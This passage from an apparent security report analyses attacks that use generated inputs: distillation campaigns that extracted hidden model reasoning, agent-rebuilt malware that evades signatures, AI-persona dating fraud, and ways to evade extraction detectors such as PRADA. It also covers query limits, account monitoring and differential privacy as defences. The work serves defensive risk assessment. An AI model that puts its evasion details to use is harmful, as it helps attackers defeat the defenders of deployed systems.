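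In the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's September report covers seven companies and gives totals for five.

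| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained its Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed on selected customers' requests and extracted hidden reasoning |
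| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted reasoning and had Claude clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations to Claude |

The totals overstate how much training material the companies obtained. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already extracted.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt, begun in early July, to extract a model's hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found related activity across more than 15,000 users. The operators got the model to reveal its reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking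 the encryption that protects it.

A limit of a few thousand queries per account per day would not have affected the average account in three of these campaigns. The users OpenAI observed sent about four requests each over the two days. In one ten-day period, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day. Even at Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the average was about 850 per account.

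### How much of this is confirmed

Outsiders can't check most of the attributions. Anthropic says it identified the companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. OpenAI, more cautiously, links only a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot and says it is unclear whether all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI also didn't say how often the attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had ties to Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

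None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied when TechInformed reported the story. Moonshot has since denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, attributing them to changes in the model's architecture.

Independent evidence supports parts of the account. Tom's Hardware describes an August paper in which researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could no longer do so after the companies acknowledged their report. This shows that the weakness existed, regardless of who exploited it.

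Reuters journalists also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and The Straits Times published their findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI models to generate training material in 2025. These projects were public and much smaller than the alleged campaigns. They show that training on US models' answers is common in China, but they don't prove any particular accusation.

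The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 in early 2025, so GPT-5 can't have helped to train the original R1, though the agencies may have had later versions in mind.

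Toner told the Senate in April that public information doesn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and considered it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Two people familiar with the developers' operations told Reuters much the same. China's commerce ministry rejected the US advisory as groundless and called distillation a neutral technique that US companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

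So far, the US government has threatened more action against distillation itself than it has taken. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of using the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October. A bill against model theft had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged its passage.

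A separate rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the advanced computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu and Moonshot may have to delay their next major models. Such delays might have shown how much the companies depended on distillation, but the companies now also face a shortage of computing power, which could cause the same delays.

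### What the copiers were short of

The companies had plenty of questions. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi submitted their own customers' conversations, some of which contained names, email addresses and company secrets. SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from resellers. Zhipu built security problems from public collections of software vulnerabilities.

The attackers also used generated questions. In February, Anthropic described large volumes of specially written prompts, and Xiaomi later had Claude write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. But real conversations were also available, and replaying customers' requests could make a campaign harder to recognise. Anthropic says that repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills are typical of distillation, whereas customers ask about many things in their own words. Anthropic still recognised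 the campaigns that replayed real requests.

The companies wanted good answers, especially ones with the reasoning written out. Such answers are expensive to produce without a leading model, and the companies got them from the target. Generated questions probably made the campaigns larger and cheaper, but the companies could have run the campaigns without them.

The campaigns provide little evidence about an attacker who wants to copy the lesion classifier, because such an attacker may lack real inputs. A company with millions of users can collect real questions for a general-purpose language model, but a rival of the lesion service may have no lesion photographs.

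### Malware and phishing

A security firm can ask a language model to rewrite known malware and then count how many versions its detector misses. This measures how robust the detector is, but only observed campaigns can show whether criminals use the method.

Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that it connects with the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and, when a product detected it, changed and rebuilt the malware until it passed. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic doesn't say how many versions the agents made, how long each took, or whether the security products used machine learning. It mentions signatures, which are descriptions of malware that defenders have seen before, so the group may not have evaded a detector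 that used machine learning.

The group already had working malware and could see whether security products detected it, so lack of data was not the obstacle. The agents saved programmers' time, which matters because defenders rely on each new signature to slow attackers down. Anthropic says that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round detections faster than defenders can produce them.

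Other observed cases are less advanced. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminals, who had used ChatGPT to refine malware and add features for avoiding detection. In September 2025, Google found malware that requested part of its code from Gemini while running, probably to make analysis harder. Google suspected it was the work of one person or a small group still testing the idea.

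In phishing, language models mainly help with writing. Google reports that an Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the target to respond. Attackers can also write messages without the bad grammar that used to give them away, and keep up a convincing conversation over several messages. Phishers already had plenty of examples, since anyone can save a genuine email, but some weren't fluent in the victim's language. Google discusses clues that people notice, and doesn't report how often the new messages get past automatic filters.

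As of early 2026, Google had not seen state-backed groups gain capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise found attackers adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it.

### Synthetic faces and voices

An identity-verification model may compare a customer's face in a short video with the photograph on a passport. A generator could help an attacker impersonate a particular person or open an account for someone who doesn't exist. Impersonation requires pictures or recordings of the person, which a general-purpose generator can't provide unless the person is famous. For an invented customer, any plausible face is enough, and the generator would replace the accomplice who would otherwise appear in the video.

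A fraud case in Anthropic's September report shows why human accomplices can still be useful. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, and another company's model made the profile pictures. But the studio paid real people to make live video calls, because the calls persuaded suspicious users that the apps were genuine. The studio apparently found hiring people easier or more reliable than generating live video of a face.

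The dating apps deceived people, not an identity-verification model. Anthropic also reports that resellers opened thousands of Claude accounts with false identities and stolen payment details, but doesn't say that they used synthetic faces or voices. Language-model developers are not well placed to observe attacks on identity-verification models, which banks and verification firms would see first.

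### Generated text in training data

An attacker who poisons training data with gibberish doesn't need a generative model. Such a model becomes more useful if the poisoned documents have to look like ordinary articles so that developers don't filter them out.

Google observed propagandists from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia using Gemini to help produce articles and other material. They had the same access to Gemini as any customer, and Google does not say how many articles they produced. Google had not found the generated text in circulation and saw no breakthrough in their capabilities. The propagandists appear to have been writing for human readers, but developers collect training text from the internet, so an article written to persuade people could also end up in a training set. It would be hard to tell from the article alone whether its author had intended this.

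Defenders have a clearer use for generated text that enters training data. Google says it can respond to distillation in ways that make the attacker's model worse, and the three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is a form of poisoning by the model's owner, who doesn't have the usual problem of getting text into the training data because the distiller collects the altered answers and trains on them. Google doesn't report how well this works, and the agencies say that Chinese companies already check answer quality to detect such measures.

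### Three meanings of "qualitatively new"

People who call these attacks qualitatively new may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different test: that an attack was impossible before, that a defence has stopped working, or that a new group of people can now attack.

An attack was impossible before generative models if it fails when the attacker replaces the generator with the best available substitute. The copying of language models doesn't meet this test, because the companies had real questions they could submit instead. The dating apps don't meet it either. Claude wrote about 169,000 messages a day, and hiring some 340 people to write 500 each would have been expensive but possible.

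Showing that a defence has stopped working requires measuring it before and after attackers start using generated material, at the same false-alarm rate. Rebuilt malware comes closest to this, because the espionage group's agents made particular signatures useless. But malware authors have always changed their programs to escape signatures, and Anthropic gives no measurements of how much faster this has become. Looking for bad grammar in phishing messages has probably become less useful too, although Google offers no figures. The protection of hidden reasoning did fail for a time, as the independent researchers confirmed, but that failure had nothing to do with a shortage of inputs, since the target models themselves revealed the reasoning.

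A new group has become capable if its members already had a motive and access but couldn't carry out the attack without the generator. Alibaba and a state espionage service don't qualify. Anthropic claims more broadly that individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its example is suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, one of whom collected 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. If Anthropic is right, the case meets the test, but what the attackers gained was expertise. Some of them belonged to an established criminal network, so they may not have been beginners.

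| Case | What the attacker was short of | Effect of generated material | Meaning met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying language models | Good answers | Generated questions made it larger and probably cheaper | None |
| Rebuilding malware | Programmers' time | Faster | Failed defence, in part |
| Phishing | Fluency and time | Cheaper and more convincing | Failed defence, if the loss is measurable |
| Dating apps | Staff to write messages | Much larger | None |
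| Propaganda articles | Writers' time | Probably cheaper | None |
| Intrusions by individuals | Expertise | Possibly made the attack feasible | New attackers, if Anthropic is right |

None of the attackers in these cases used generated examples because real ones were unavailable. The laboratory attacks on image classifiers could still meet the third meaning, for instance if someone without any photographs copied a classifier of cracked windscreens. The lack of a known case like this is reassuring only to the extent that someone would be likely to report one.

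### Why companies disclose some attacks and not others

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports US limits on chip exports to China, and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. It said that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends significantly on what they extract from US models, so this progress isn't evidence that the limits have failed. High counts of fraudulent exchanges make that argument more persuasive. Fortune (2026) reported the accusations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

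These interests are a reason to be careful with claims about how much distillation matters, but they don't show that the campaigns are invented. Some of Anthropic's disclosures are embarrassing, such as its admission that one banned operator regained access within days. Reports by several companies also carry more weight than one company's, though less than if the companies worked separately. Anthropic shares technical evidence with other developers, so they may repeat each other's mistakes.

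Other attacks probably go unreported. A company can disclose only what it detects, and the most successful attackers are the hardest to detect. Anthropic describes its cases as notable examples, so their number doesn't show how common such attacks are. A smaller company has less reason to disclose an attack, since news of a copied model could worry customers without giving the company any influence over policy.

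Attacks that use generated images are especially easy to miss. Someone who runs a free image generator on their own computer leaves no record with the generator's developer. The lesion company would see only a customer who uploads many photographs, as busy clinics do. Even if the company became suspicious, it might not be able to tell whether the photographs were generated or came from a public collection.

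## How defenders should reassess the risk

A company should find out which of its risk estimates and defences assumed that attackers had no suitable data. It can do this without deciding whether attacks with generated inputs are new. If it can't tell generated photographs from real ones, it shouldn't wait for a confirmed attack of this kind before revising its risk assessment, because it may never see one.

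The revision takes five steps:

1. List what outsiders can see and submit, counting every registered customer as an outsider.
2. Replace the assumption "attackers lack our data" with "attackers know our class names and can generate examples".
3. Estimate again what each attack would cost, using the cheapest inputs that would work.
4. Rank the attacks by the yearly loss each is likely to cause.
5. Attack the model with generated inputs and correct the estimates.

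For the lesion service, the list in step 1 would include the confidence vectors, the class names, the price of a query, the daily limit on images and the checks on new customers. Those checks matter as much as the limit, because someone with ten accounts can submit ten times as many images.

Hiding the class names rarely helps. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, describes attackers finding the names through repeated queries, configuration files or documentation. Clinics also need the diagnosis in words, so they can't replace the names with codes. A factory could use codes such as "fault 17", but the Stealix attack needed only one real image per class and no names, so the factory should also check whether outsiders can obtain example images.

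### The lesion classifier before and after

Suppose the company had assumed a rival would need to spend £20,000 licensing clinical photographs. The company charges £1 per image, and the rival's labour costs £5,000. The rival makes 9,000 queries with real images or about 11,000 with generated ones, following the skin-cancer experiment by Ye and colleagues.

| Source of inputs | Inputs | Queries | Labour | Total |
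|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed photographs | £20,000 | £9,000 | £5,000 | £34,000 |
| Generated photographs | Almost nothing | £11,000 | £5,000 | £16,000 |
| Public photographs | Nothing | £9,000 | £5,000 | £14,000 |

The generator cuts the estimate by more than half, but public photographs cut it further, so the company's old figure was too high even without a generator. The totals assume that all three sources produce equally good surrogates, which the test in step 5 should check. For a classifier of cracked windscreens, the generator might well be the cheapest source.

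Next, the company multiplies the harm from each attack by the chance that it succeeds in a given year. The figures below are invented to show how the three views of generated inputs affect the ranking. The table omits poisoning because the company doesn't retrain its classifier on uploaded photographs.

| Attack | Harm | Old assessment | New threat | Older line of attacks | Minor change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
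| Extraction | £1,000,000 | £20,000 (2%) | £60,000 (6%) | £50,000 (5%) | £20,000 (2%) |
| Fraudulent claims | £100,000 | £15,000 (15%) | £30,000 (30%) | £25,000 (25%) | £15,000 (15%) |
| Membership inference | £2,000,000 | £10,000 (0.5%) | £40,000 (2%) | £20,000 (1%) | £10,000 (0.5%) |
| Inversion | £200,000 | £2,000 (1%) | £4,000 (2%) | £3,000 (1.5%) | £2,000 (1%) |

If generated inputs are a new threat, they give the insurer the images it lacked for training shadow models, and membership inference moves from third place to second. If they continue an older line of attacks, the insurer could already get most of the images it needed from public photographs. The old probabilities were then too low from the start, but the ranking stays the same. If the change is minor, the same people still lack the queries, skill or motive to attack, and neither the probabilities nor the ranking changes. A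 company that assumes the strongest attacker would ignore the probabilities and rank by harm alone, which puts membership inference first.

Fraudulent claims rise because a claimant no longer has to alter a photograph of a harmless mole and can instead generate a picture of a melanoma. The classifier would label that picture correctly, so a threat model limited to misclassification would miss the fraud. MITRE's definition of evasion covers it by including any deepfake that fools a model expecting authentic data. Claimants could always have copied a melanoma from a textbook, but an insurer might find the original with an image search, while a newly generated picture has no original to find.

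For extraction, the older-line column fits this company best, since public photographs are the cheapest source. The evidence for moving membership inference up is weaker. Ye and colleagues' attack found 4.9 per cent of members on the skin-cancer task at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If 50 of an insurer's 10,000 applicants were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag two or three of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. More shadow models might improve the attack considerably, so the company should test that before setting a figure.

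### Testing with generated inputs

The company can run a better test than most researchers because it can measure fidelity on the hospital photographs it holds. Its testers should build the attack without those photographs, using what a rival could get: an ordinary account, the class names, a public generator and a textbook picture of each diagnosis. They should also know how the company's defences work, since a real attacker may find out.

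To find where the risk comes from, the testers would train three surrogates: one on generated images labelled by the target, one on public photographs labelled by the target, and one on generated images labelled only by their prompts. Suppose these agree with the target on 84, 88 and 80 per cent of hospital photographs respectively. With generated images, querying the target then adds only four percentage points, and even with a perfect query limit an attacker could build a copy that agrees with the target on 80 per cent of the photographs. If the surrogate trained without queries reached only 60 per cent, the limit would protect much more.

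The testers should run the attack on the live service without warning the staff who monitor it, to learn whether they notice. For membership inference, they should compare how well the attack works with shadow models trained on generated images and with ones trained on public images, at a low false-positive rate. The company should repeat the tests when it changes the interface or when much better generators appear, since generators that now produce poor retinal images may improve within a year.

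### Sorting defences by what they assume

Surveys usually sort defences by when they act. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) distinguishes detection during querying, prevention, proof of ownership after a theft, and combinations of these. Sorting defences by what they assume about the attacker is more useful for reassessing risk.

| Defence | What it assumes | If inputs look natural | Cost to honest users |
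|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping training data private | Attackers can't get similar inputs | Little protection against extraction | None |
| Detecting unnatural queries | Attack queries differ from customers' queries | Weaker | False alarms and delays |
| Query limits | Extra accounts are hard to get | Unchanged | Busy clinics have to wait |
| Coarser outputs | Attackers need detailed scores | Unchanged | Less information about uncertainty |
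| Account monitoring | Attacks leave a pattern across queries or accounts | Mostly unchanged | Less privacy, some wrongful suspensions |
| Ownership marks | A copy inherits the mark | Weaker if the copy owes little to the target | Usually small |
| Differentially private training | Nothing about the attacker's data | Unchanged | Lower accuracy |

Keeping the hospital photographs private is still essential for the patients' sake. The company just can't count it as a defence against copying.

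Ownership marks, or watermarks, are signals that an owner builds into a model and later looks for in a suspected copy. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), they can provide strong evidence of ownership but don't prevent extraction. Generated data could weaken that evidence, because a surrogate that learns mostly from prompt labels learns less from the target and is less likely to pick up the mark.

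### Detectors of unnatural queries

*PRADA* (2018) introduced an early detector that looks at how a customer's queries are spaced. For each new query x that the target assigns to class c, it computes the distance to the nearest of that customer's earlier queries in the class:

d(x) = min over y in G_c of ‖x − y‖

G_c is a stored selection of earlier queries. PRADA assumes that distances between ordinary queries roughly follow a normal distribution. It checks this with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for normally distributed data, and raises an alarm when the statistic falls below a threshold, such as 0.94.

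This detector works well against the seed-set attack of Papernot and colleagues, which creates each new image by changing every pixel of an earlier one by the same amount. Many of the distances between images are then nearly equal, so their distribution is far from normal. An attacker can hide the pattern by varying the amount or by adding dummy queries. On a classifier of German traffic signs, hiding 6,680 attack queries took 41,160 dummies. At £1 per query, that would add £41,160 to the cost of the attack, so even a detector that attackers can evade may be worth having.

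Attacks that don't start from real seeds are harder for PRADA to catch. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 synthetic images used against a digit classifier and was too slow for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) likewise finds PRADA unsuitable for detecting DFME or attacks that submit unrelated real photographs.

None of these tests used images from a text-to-image model. Different generated pictures of melanomas would probably be spaced much like real photographs, so PRADA might well miss them. It might do better against Ye and colleagues' full attack, which submits thousands of noisy copies of generated images. That attack is much less effective without the noise, so a detector that forced attackers to leave it out could still be useful.

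Many later defences also depend on attack queries looking unusual. *T2S* (2026) explains that defences which alter a model's answers to disrupt copying usually assume that an attacker's queries resemble the training data less than a customer's do, and that malicious queries are hard to identify in practice. One newer detector, SAME, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary inputs rebuilds strange ones badly, so SAME flags inputs with large errors. A convincing picture of a melanoma should produce only a small error.

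*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) points out that a query detector has access only to the submitted queries, not to how the attacker uses the answers or what the surrogate learns from them.

*DiMEx* (2026) proposes a detector aimed specifically at generated queries. The owner trains a main model M₀ and N smaller models Sᵢ, each on part of the training data, and measures how many of them agree with the main model about a query:

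C(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[M₀(x) = Sᵢ(x)]

A low agreement score suggests that someone optimised the image against the main model, since the smaller models have different decision boundaries. A second check looks for sequences of queries that seem to follow an optimisation process. The method could catch images that an attacker has pushed towards the boundary, but an ordinary generated image of a melanoma would probably get the same answer from every model. It could also mistake honest queries for attacks. If a clinic uploads an image of an unusual lesion and only five of ten smaller models agree with the main one, the detector would flag the image, even though unusual cases are where the clinic most needs help.

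*MISLEADER* (Cheng, 2025) drops the assumption that attack queries look unusual. The method trains a group of models to answer ordinary inputs accurately while making those answers less useful for training a copy. During training, it imitates the attacker's queries by altering the available data. Cheng reports that the method preserves accuracy and makes extraction harder, but a company should test it with images from a current generator, which may differ from the altered ones used in training.

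### Query limits and account monitoring

A query limit works equally well on real and generated images. If the lesion service allowed 100 images per account per day, the 11,000-query attack would take one account 110 days and ten accounts 11 days. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces entries from *ATLAS*, limits control how much an attacker can learn and how accurately. A clinic that photographs 150 lesions a day would need a higher allowance, which the company could grant after checking the clinic's identity.

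The weak point is the number of accounts an attacker can open. In March 2026, *ATLAS* added an entry on resellers of access to AI services, who spread traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms. Medical services can require more proof of identity than a general-purpose chatbot can, so a rival may find it harder to open 50 accounts posing as clinics than 50 chatbot accounts.

Monitoring whole accounts can also make a mediocre detector useful. GPT-4o recognised about half of Ye and colleagues' synthetic data. They argue that losing half matters little, because their attack isn't very sensitive to the amount of data and an attacker can generate more. Their own figures weaken the first claim, since halving the number of generated images lowered the CIFAR-10 surrogate's score by almost 11 percentage points. Generating more images would make up for the loss, but would also give the company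 more suspicious uploads to detect.

Suppose the company suspends an account if the detector flags at least three of ten images. With a detection rate of 50 per cent, the rule catches an attacker 95 per cent of the time. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of real photographs, an honest clinic faces suspension about once in 9,000 batches of ten. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent, the clinic faces suspension about once in 14 batches, which would make the rule unworkable, so the company would have to measure its own detector's false-alarm rate. These figures also hold only if errors are independent, but a clinic whose camera sharpens every picture might trigger many false alarms at once.

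### Coarser and noisier answers

The company can also return less detail. PromptRiskDB lists options including showing fewer results, using broader classes and rounding the scores. *ES Attack* tested two such restrictions. On CIFAR-10, rounding the scores lowered the surrogate's accuracy only from 80.79 to 80.31 per cent, while returning only the highest scores lowered it to 69.64 per cent. On MNIST, the surrogate did better with either restriction than without, so coarser answers don't always help the company.

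A lesion classifier with two classes has few scores to hide, so the main option would be to return only the predicted label. But a clinic could then no longer distinguish a 51 per cent chance of melanoma from a 99 per cent chance. Returning one of three bands (probably harmless, uncertain or probably melanoma) would keep some of that information and give an attacker less than exact scores would.

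Ye and colleagues instead tested adding normally distributed noise, with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.1, to every score. All figures are percentages, first without the noise and then with it.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction: surrogate's accuracy | 81.6 / 74.5 | 80.6 / 72.4 |
| Extraction: fidelity | 82.7 / 73.8 | 86.7 / 73.9 |
| Membership inference: members found at a 1 per cent false-positive rate | 3.2 / 2.2 | 4.4 / 2.7 |
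| Inversion: reconstructions assigned to the correct class | 60.8 / 58.3 | 61.7 / 58.6 |

The noise hurt extraction most. It had little effect on how often inversion produced the correct class, but it made the reconstructions less exact. On CIFAR-10, their average squared error rose from 0.367 to 0.475.

These figures probably overstate the protection against theft, because the attacker didn't adapt. An attacker facing heavy noise could ignore the target's scores and use the classes in the prompts as labels. Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 surrogate did better with such labels alone than Ye and colleagues' surrogate did with noisy answers, although the two studies used different set-ups.

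Honest users have no such alternative. A variance of 0.1 is a standard deviation of about 0.32, on scores that run from 0 to 1. If the classifier gives a lesion 0.60 for melanoma and 0.40 for a harmless mole, independent noise on the two scores would reverse their order a third of the time. Even scores of 0.95 and 0.05 would be reversed about 2 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the noise could seriously harm uses such as medical diagnosis. The company could add only noise that leaves the top class unchanged, but *D-ADD* notes that this offers almost no protection against attackers who train on hard labels, since they keep the top class and discard everything else.

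### A bound that holds whatever the attacker knows

Differential privacy offers a firmer defence against membership inference, because it limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every set S of possible models

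P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means that adding or removing one record hardly changes which models are likely to result. The δ allows for a small probability that this protection fails.

The bound on membership inference follows directly. Take any attack, and let S contain the models for which the attacker would conclude that a certain record was in the training data. If D contains the record and D′ doesn't, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate (TPR) and the one on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

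TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With differential privacy at ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, no attack can find more than about 2.7 per cent of the training set's members on average. The derivation covers every possible attack, so the bound holds even if the attacker has a perfect generator, thousands of shadow models or every other photograph in the training set. Ye and colleagues' strongest attack found 24.7 per cent of members on a classifier trained without differential privacy.

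The bound weakens quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at a 1 per cent false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 per cent |
| 1 | 2.7 per cent |
| 2 | 7.4 per cent |
| 3 | 20.1 per cent |
| 4 | 54.6 per cent |

The lesion company also has to decide what counts as one record. If it protects single photographs at ε = 1 but a patient contributed three, the guarantee for that patient is only as strong as ε = 3. Treating all of a patient's photographs as one record avoids this but requires more noise.

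The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps each example's influence on every update and then adds noise. This lowers accuracy, probably most for rare diagnoses, where the model has few examples to learn from. NIST (2025) notes that organisations often choose a large ε to limit this loss, citing the 2020 US census, whose published data used ε = 19.61. At that value, the formula puts no useful limit on an attack's success at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Actual leakage may be much lower than the bound allows, so NIST recommends measuring it as well, for instance by planting artificial records in the training data and checking whether an attack can detect them.

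The output noise that Ye and colleagues tested gives no comparable guarantee. Ordinary training doesn't limit how much one photograph can affect the model, so in the worst case, removing one could change an answer from certain melanoma to certain mole. To hide that change in a single answer, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise would need a standard deviation of more than 5, and theirs was 0.32. Each further answer would weaken the guarantee. An attacker could also submit the same photograph 100 times and average the answers, which would reduce the noise to about 0.03. If the service always added the same noise to the same photograph, the attacker might be able to submit slightly different versions of it instead. With DP-SGD, the company adds the noise during training, and the guarantee covers any number of later queries.

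The bound doesn't stop extraction, because it protects individual records and a thief wants what the model learned from all of them together. The company could publish a differentially private model's parameters without weakening the guarantee to patients, but its rivals would then have the model. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent an inversion attack from producing an image of a generic melanoma, which need not depend on any one patient's photograph.

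### What official guidance counts as a resource

NIST lists six attacker capabilities for predictive models, and having a generator isn't one of them. NIST treats data as part of the attacker's knowledge, but even without inside knowledge, an ordinary customer can use a generator to get data similar to a gray-box attacker's, though usually less accurate.

NIST's examples of real attacks include generated inputs. The identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people used deepfakes, while others wore masks or showed pictures of someone else. NIST also warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around the query limits and suspicious-query detection used to defend against extraction.

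MITRE's catalogue comes closer to counting a generator as a resource. Its July 2026 version lists generative AI among the tools that attackers obtain and gives this technique its highest maturity rating, "realized". The uses it names are deepfakes, malicious commands, phishing and text planted for retrieval systems to find. One more use is missing because of a broken link. The entry on building surrogates, which MITRE calls proxy models, mentions representative datasets, replication through queries and pre-trained models, but not generated training inputs. A company using the catalogue as a checklist would have to connect the two entries itself, for example by adding "with generated inputs" to the entry on replication.

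In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on the copying of language models, where attackers already had plenty of questions to use. The agencies recommend altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This advice applies regardless of where the copiers get their inputs, but it would be dangerous for the lesion service to follow because, if the company wrongly suspected a clinic, it would send altered diagnoses to real patients.
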